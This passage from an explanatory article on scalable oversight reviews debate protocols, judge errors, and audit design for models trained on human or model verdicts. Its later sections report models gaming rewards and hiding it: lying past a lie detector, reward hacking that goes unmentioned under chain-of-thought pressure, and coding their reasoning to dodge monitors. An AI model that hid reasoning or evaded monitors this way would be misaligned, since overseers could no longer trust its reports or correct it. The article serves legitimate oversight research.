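$$\frac{a_k\,(q_k - p_k)}{\rho^{k}},$$

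where $p_k$ is Bob's earlier probability and $q_k$ is the new one. The value of $a_k$ is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever she gains. The number $\rho$ (rho) limits how sensitive her argument may be to errors. It is greater than 1 in any interesting case, so the stakes rise in every round. An honest Alice can therefore recover her earlier losses when Bob's false estimates finally meet a human verdict.

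In the prime number example, Bob runs the fast test and gives Alice's claim a probability near zero. He says that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range has a 90% chance of containing none. If Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low, then before the adjustment for stakes she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so she averages zero. To beat Bob, she would have to know something about the ranges that he doesn't.

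The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Alice has a stable argument for her answer if it is true. In a stable argument, if each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho$% chance. When a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, $\rho$ is 10.
- She can work out the correct answer to every subclaim that she uses.
- Bob can adapt to Alice's strategy after she has settled on one, and has somewhat more computing power than she does.
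- The human judges the final, simple claims correctly.

The protocol rejects a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments are that unstable. They revised the paper in July 2026 to correct an error in how the original theorem defined stability.

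Bob's extra computation could be a serious practical problem. The proven bound on it contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten, so each step of the argument has to contain few subclaims.

The guarantee also doesn't cover whether real models would learn these strategies. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small Llama models (one to eight billion parameters) to play the game on reading questions. Bob's estimates stayed erratic, Alice's average reward stayed around zero or below, and her subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

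Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and argue that scale isn't the only reason for the failure. Their evidence is weak. In the main setup, Alice's model received only about 20 updates and barely changed, and the judgments at the end of each debate were noisy. The experiment shows that training is difficult with small models, but it didn't get far enough to test the protocol. It also didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

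### A protocol with stronger guarantees

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replaced Bob's probabilities with random checks. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. A rule that everyone accepts in advance, such as a majority vote, must lead from these answers to her claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit $\rho$, Alice loses immediately.
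3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with higher probabilities for those that matter more to the conclusion.
4. They repeat this for $d$ levels, and a human checks the last claim.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and that a majority is enough to justify it. If fewer than 50 actually support it, she has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66, so checking one at random has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If she had claimed 50 of the 99, a single misdescribed paper could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. With a limit of 4, her first argument passes and her second loses immediately.

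In general, each run catches a false claim with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. With two levels ($d = 2$) and a limit of 4 ($\rho = 4$), that is 1 in 16, so 47 independent runs would catch at least 95% of false claims. If each paper depended on 99 smaller claims, a complete check would mean examining 9,801 of them.

This guarantee covers every individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate only guarantees good results on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob no longer has to adapt to Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they haven't tested it. An honest Alice still has to find an argument with low sensitivity and answer all of its subclaims. The researchers also prove that any protocol that can access human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers needs a number of questions roughly proportional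 to $\rho^d$, so delicate arguments still take many questions to check.

The protocol depends heavily on people judging the final claims correctly, because it needs repeated runs. If the human is wrong 1% of the time and Alice loses everything after a single failed check, an honest Alice has a 38% chance of losing within 47 runs. With a 5% error rate, the chance is 91%. Counting her failed checks would be fairer, but it would separate honest from dishonest answers only if human errors were much rarer than 1 in 16.

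### Rare mistakes by the judge

Judge errors could do even more damage when debaters have to learn from the verdicts. Most theory assumes the debaters already know how the judge will decide. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In each round of its model, the debaters see a new question, propose an answer, present arguments and receive a verdict. They never see the correct answer, and the researchers count how many proposed answers are wrong.

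In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each round, a few false labels cause limited harm. Over time, the learner's error rate can approach the share of labels that are false. Lechner and colleagues prove that wrong verdicts can do much more harm in debate. On some problems, the best learner makes at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of $d \times k$ mistakes if the judge gets $k$ rounds wrong, where $d$ measures the difficulty of learning, not the number of levels. If $d$ is 20, ten wrong verdicts could cause 200 wrong answers, up to a constant factor.

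This is partly because the judge decides only whether a particular set of arguments supports an answer. The debaters have to infer both how the judge works and what the truth is from these verdicts, and they have no correct answers to check their inferences against.

Lechner and colleagues also construct a case in which debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake, while opponents who each minimize their own regret can be wrong half the time. Their results are worst cases on purpose-built problems. Kenton and colleagues' judge made many errors and its generator still improved, so typical training may tolerate judge errors much better. But the theory gives developers a reason to measure how much harm a judge's errors do instead of assuming that a 1% error rate is harmless.

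### What carries over to human judges

A critic that gains whatever the generator loses would have the same incentive to attack correct answers if the judge were a person, and a person who can't check an objection may believe it. The theoretical results also apply to human judges who meet the assumptions about accuracy.

The specific tricks are less likely to carry over to human judges. A person probably wouldn't accept a solution because it contained a comment written to look like the judge's, but might get tired or trust a confident tone. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, so the judge's weaknesses may differ from a person's. The word limits in their study are therefore a poor guide to how much a human judge should read.

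Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't expect people to judge training debates, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. They want people to design the rules, audit the results and improve the protocol instead. Human judges could still test whether the model judge is a good substitute for them. Researchers could save debates from the beginning, middle and end of a training run, have people judge them, and score the verdicts against an answer key. If people's errors increased while the model judge's MCC stayed flat, the debaters would have learned to mislead people in ways that the model judge's MCC doesn't capture.

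## Auditing high scorers without rewarding concealment

Checking a high scorer against ground truth is straightforward, but deciding how to use the result is harder. If the result feeds back into training, the audit becomes part of the score, and the system can learn to fool the auditor as well as the judges.

### Running the audit

Suppose a company has trained a model on users' votes, and the new version wins far more votes than the old one. An auditor could check it as follows:

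1. Draw questions at random from those that users ask, and get correct answers from experts who haven't seen either version's output. Complaints can't replace a random sample, since users complain only about errors they notice.
2. Collect answers to these questions from the old version and the new one.
3. Show the answers to judges like the original voters, without saying which version wrote them, and calculate the false positive rate for each version.
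4. Show the same answers to fresh judges who have more time, the original sources or relevant training.
5. Give the new version the same questions in a setting where it has no reason to expect a judge.

Questions mixed into ordinary voting can supply some of the data for step 3. Step 4 shows whether better evidence would solve the problem. If well-informed judges accept nearly as many wrong answers as ordinary judges do, the company needs an answer key or a different kind of task.

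For step 5, the auditor could present each question once as a chat with voting buttons and once as a line in an automated data-processing job. If the model fabricates more in the chat, the prospect of a judge may be the reason. But the two settings also differ in other ways, and the model may recognize either one as a test. Finding no difference wouldn't rule out that the model learned to fabricate from judges, because a habit learned that way can persist without them. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors, for example, kept fabricating in tasks they hadn't trained on.

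### How many wrong answers the audit needs

Only wrong answers count toward the false positive rate, so they determine how large the sample has to be. To detect a change from a rate of $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

wrong answers from each version, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. With 80% power, the audit would detect a real change of this size four times out of five.

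| False positive rate, old version | New version | Wrong answers needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 1,094 |
| 20% | 35% | 138 |
| 41% | 65% | 67 |

The change in the last row is roughly as large as the one Wen and colleagues found in one of their reading experiments. A change that large is easy to detect, but detecting a five-point rise takes over a thousand wrong answers per version, so a small audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing changed.

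A model that gets 30% of its answers wrong must answer 460 questions to produce 138 errors, and one that gets 10% wrong must answer 1,380. The formula assumes that verdicts are independent. If each judge reviews ten wrong answers, and verdicts from the same judge have a correlation of 0.05 because some people are more gullible than others, the number of errors needed rises from 138 to about 200.

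The false positive rate can rise even as users accept fewer errors. In the two invented pools from the earlier calculation, the rate rises by about the same amount over two rounds of selection, to 58% in the easy pool and 55% in the hard one. But the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted falls from 15% to 10% in the easy pool and rises from 27% to 42% in the hard one. The auditor should report both figures and, like Wen and colleagues, compare the versions on questions that both versions got wrong.

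### When the audit becomes a penalty

An obvious use for an audit is to subtract points for whatever it finds. Suppose deceiving the judge adds 0.3 to the reward, and the system loses 0.5 if the auditor catches it. If the auditor catches a share $d$ of deceptions, deceiving changes the average reward by

$$0.3 - 0.5d.$$

At 80% detection, deception loses 0.1 points on average. At 40%, it gains 0.1. The break-even point is 60%.

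One auditor can easily have both detection rates, catching, say, 80% of invented quotations but only 40% of misleading omissions. Suppose each appears in 10% of answers and the rest are honest. If selection multiplies the share of each kind by $e^{10r}$, where $r$ is its average gain or loss, invented quotations fall to 3% of answers and misleading omissions rise to 25%. Deception rises from 20% to 28% of answers, but the auditor still flags about 12% of all answers. A developer who looked only at invented quotations would wrongly think the penalty had reduced deception.

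Raising the penalty helps only if the auditor flags deceptive answers more often than honest ones. If the auditor flags a share $d$ of deceptive answers and a share $f$ of honest ones, the penalty has to exceed $0.3/(d-f)$ to make deception unprofitable. With 40% detection and 5% false alarms, that is about 0.86 points. With 10% detection and the same false alarm rate, it is 6 points, and honest answers would lose an average of 0.3 points to false alarms.

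Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it treats the detection rate as fixed. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a small Llama model with a lie detector that reads a model's internal activations. In one example, an app's log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The model can admit the incident or deny it. The researchers simulated raters who gave 2 points to a lie the detector missed, 1 point to the truth, and −1 point to a lie the detector caught.

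When the detector caught 57% of the lies in the original data, 93% of the trained model's answers were lies. The average reward for lying wouldn't have predicted this, since at 57% detection a typical lie earns 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 × 1 = 0.29 points, far less than the truth. But during training, the model learned to word its lies in ways that the detector missed. An auditor's success with known examples can therefore greatly overstate how well it will do once a system trains against it.

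The detector scored many of the evasive answers as more suspicious than honest answers, but not by enough to flag them. A stricter threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. An auditor could keep a stricter threshold in reserve to catch such answers.

### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor can read the reasoning as well as the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that checking this reasoning for misbehavior can work far better than checking actions and outputs alone. When the reasoning reveals a plan to cheat, a developer may be tempted to penalize the model for writing the plan down.

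Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of putting direct pressure on a model's written reasoning during training. Google analyzed one such training run for reward hacks, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

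If the 26% increase applies to all hacks, there were 126 at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline. Training may have favored solutions whose reasoning didn't mention hacking, including ones that cheated silently, so the result doesn't show that the model planned to hide anything.

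No human judge took part, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well people would audit. But the incentive is the same when the auditor is a person, because penalizing the misbehavior an auditor can see rewards a system for making it less visible as well as for stopping it.

### The 2025 experiments and what came after

Cundy and Gleave describe a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues had a monitor read a model's reasoning and penalize plans to hack the reward. The model changed its reasoning to avoid triggering the monitor. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model kept hacking the reward.

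Skaf and colleagues tested whether a model could keep using its written reasoning while avoiding banned words. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on multiplication problems and penalized the asterisk it used as a multiplication sign, and the model switched to "times". After they banned about 70 alternatives, it used a different Unicode character that looks like an asterisk.

In another task, the model had to track a coin through a series of flips without writing "heads" or "tails", and it learned to write "R" and "L" instead. To test whether the model relied on these letters, the researchers inserted a fixed letter at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to guessing, so the model was using the letters to keep track of the coin. In a third task, the model also replaced characters' names that it had never seen during training.

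These results are limited because the monitor only searched for banned strings, and a person reading "R" and "L" would soon work out what they meant. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) distinguishes reasoning in a code from reasoning in text that looks innocent. Skaf and colleagues demonstrated only reasoning in a code. Innocent-looking hidden reasoning was much harder for models to learn, whether from examples in the prompt, further training on examples or reinforcement learning. An attentive reader therefore has a better chance of at least noticing something odd than the 2025 experiments suggested.

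It is less clear how long this will last. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what their reasoning revealed. By November, Pachocki (2026) and colleagues at OpenAI had reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase that control. They expect monitoring to become harder as models become more capable, though they call their measures imperfect.

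OpenAI has also accidentally let graders see models' reasoning during training, and its investigation found no clear damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* agrees that the evidence rules out a huge effect, but argues that a weaker effect could have escaped OpenAI's tests and still done serious harm. An audit too small to detect a five-point rise could also miss a harmful effect.

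Some of the damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards the model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model has none to evade. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, including one that had been trained against a monitor. Other researchers had deliberately controlled how such test models went wrong, so a developer who doesn't know what has gone wrong may find it harder to confirm the repair.

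### When penalties worked

Penalties don't always lead to concealment. Wei and colleagues' penalty cut forbidden tactics by more than half, though it reduced pressure more than distortions of fact. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, training with a detector that caught 95% of lies produced a model that lied in only 8% of its answers. A stronger pull toward the starting model also favored honesty, as did training on fixed pairs of answers instead of the model's own attempts, which gave the model less chance to discover what the detector missed.

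In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) kept changing the penalties during training. They trained a model to write replies for a clinical counselor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. Every five steps, a second language model read 32 replies, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward, and could add a new penalty. A third model then checked every reply for the habits on the current list.

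When the model was trained without penalties, about 60% of its replies eventually began with "Okay", and its score on an outside counseling benchmark peaked at 3.69 before falling to 3.37. With penalties, the score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. Penalties also helped with short stories, where the model trained without them had used the word "galactic" in almost every story.

These habits may have been unusually suitable for a penalty, because a model can't hide that it began a reply with "Okay". It can hide other behavior, such as by taking a shortcut without mentioning it or leaving out a fact that the auditor doesn't know. Penalties are probably safer when the auditor can see the behavior itself.

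Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons that demonstrated the known habits. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test data. The model they trained with it still learned to exploit it, mostly through different habits. A developer who corrects a judge's known mistakes therefore has to audit again for new ones.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Applied to penalties, this method might show during a run whether detected fabrication is falling because the model fabricates less or because it hides fabrication better.

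### What to do with the results

The safest default is to keep audit results out of the reward and use them to decide whether to release a model. This still selects for models that pass the audit, but only weakly. Suppose half of a company's training runs produce a deceptive model, and the audit catches 80% of deceptive models and passes every honest one. If the company releases the first model that passes, the chance that it is deceptive is 0.10/0.60, or 17%. Repeating the audit won't lower that figure if it would miss the same models again, so the company needs a second audit with different questions and checkers.

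Keeping audit results separate from training takes some care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that accidentally training against a model's chain of thought can mislead later assessments, because an auditor may mistake deliberate misbehavior for an error if the reasoning doesn't reveal the intention. Later models that learn from the affected model's reasoning could inherit the problem. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on reading the reasoning, which limits the immediate harm.

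Rotating auditors helps if they have different blind spots, but it can be less effective than using them together. Suppose that, under the hypothetical penalty used earlier, one auditor catches 90% of invented quotations and 10% of misleading omissions, while another does the reverse. With only the first auditor, omissions gain an average of 0.25 points. If the auditors take turns, each tactic has a 50% chance of detection and still gains an average of 0.05 points. If both check every answer independently, they catch each tactic 91% of the time, and each loses about 0.16 points on average. When using two auditors on every answer is too expensive, taking turns is better than relying on one, but a third auditor should stay out of training to measure what the others miss.

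Another option is to reward admissions of uncertainty, which doesn't require anyone to detect deception. In the earlier example, judges accept 80% of correct answers, 70% of persuasive wrong ones and 10% of "I don't know" answers. Adding 0.65 points to each "I don't know" would raise its average reward to 0.75. A system that is right with probability $c$ averages 0.7 + 0.1$c$ when it answers persuasively, so it would do better to answer only if it was more than 50% sure.

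The reward for admitting ignorance has to be set quite precisely. A correct answer scores only 0.05 points more than an admission of ignorance. If judges accepted 74% of correct answers instead of 80%, a system that knew the answer would score higher by pretending not to know it, which would also be concealment. The designer therefore needs good estimates of the judges' acceptance rates and should include some questions that the system is known to be able to answer.

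Discarding the protocol makes sense when honest participants can't compete, as in the imitation game. It also makes sense when selection keeps increasing the share of accepted errors and better-informed judges can't catch them. Any score that replaces it will also need an audit. The company can still use the old protocol to measure what users like or how easily a model fools them, as long as the score doesn't influence training or the choice of model.
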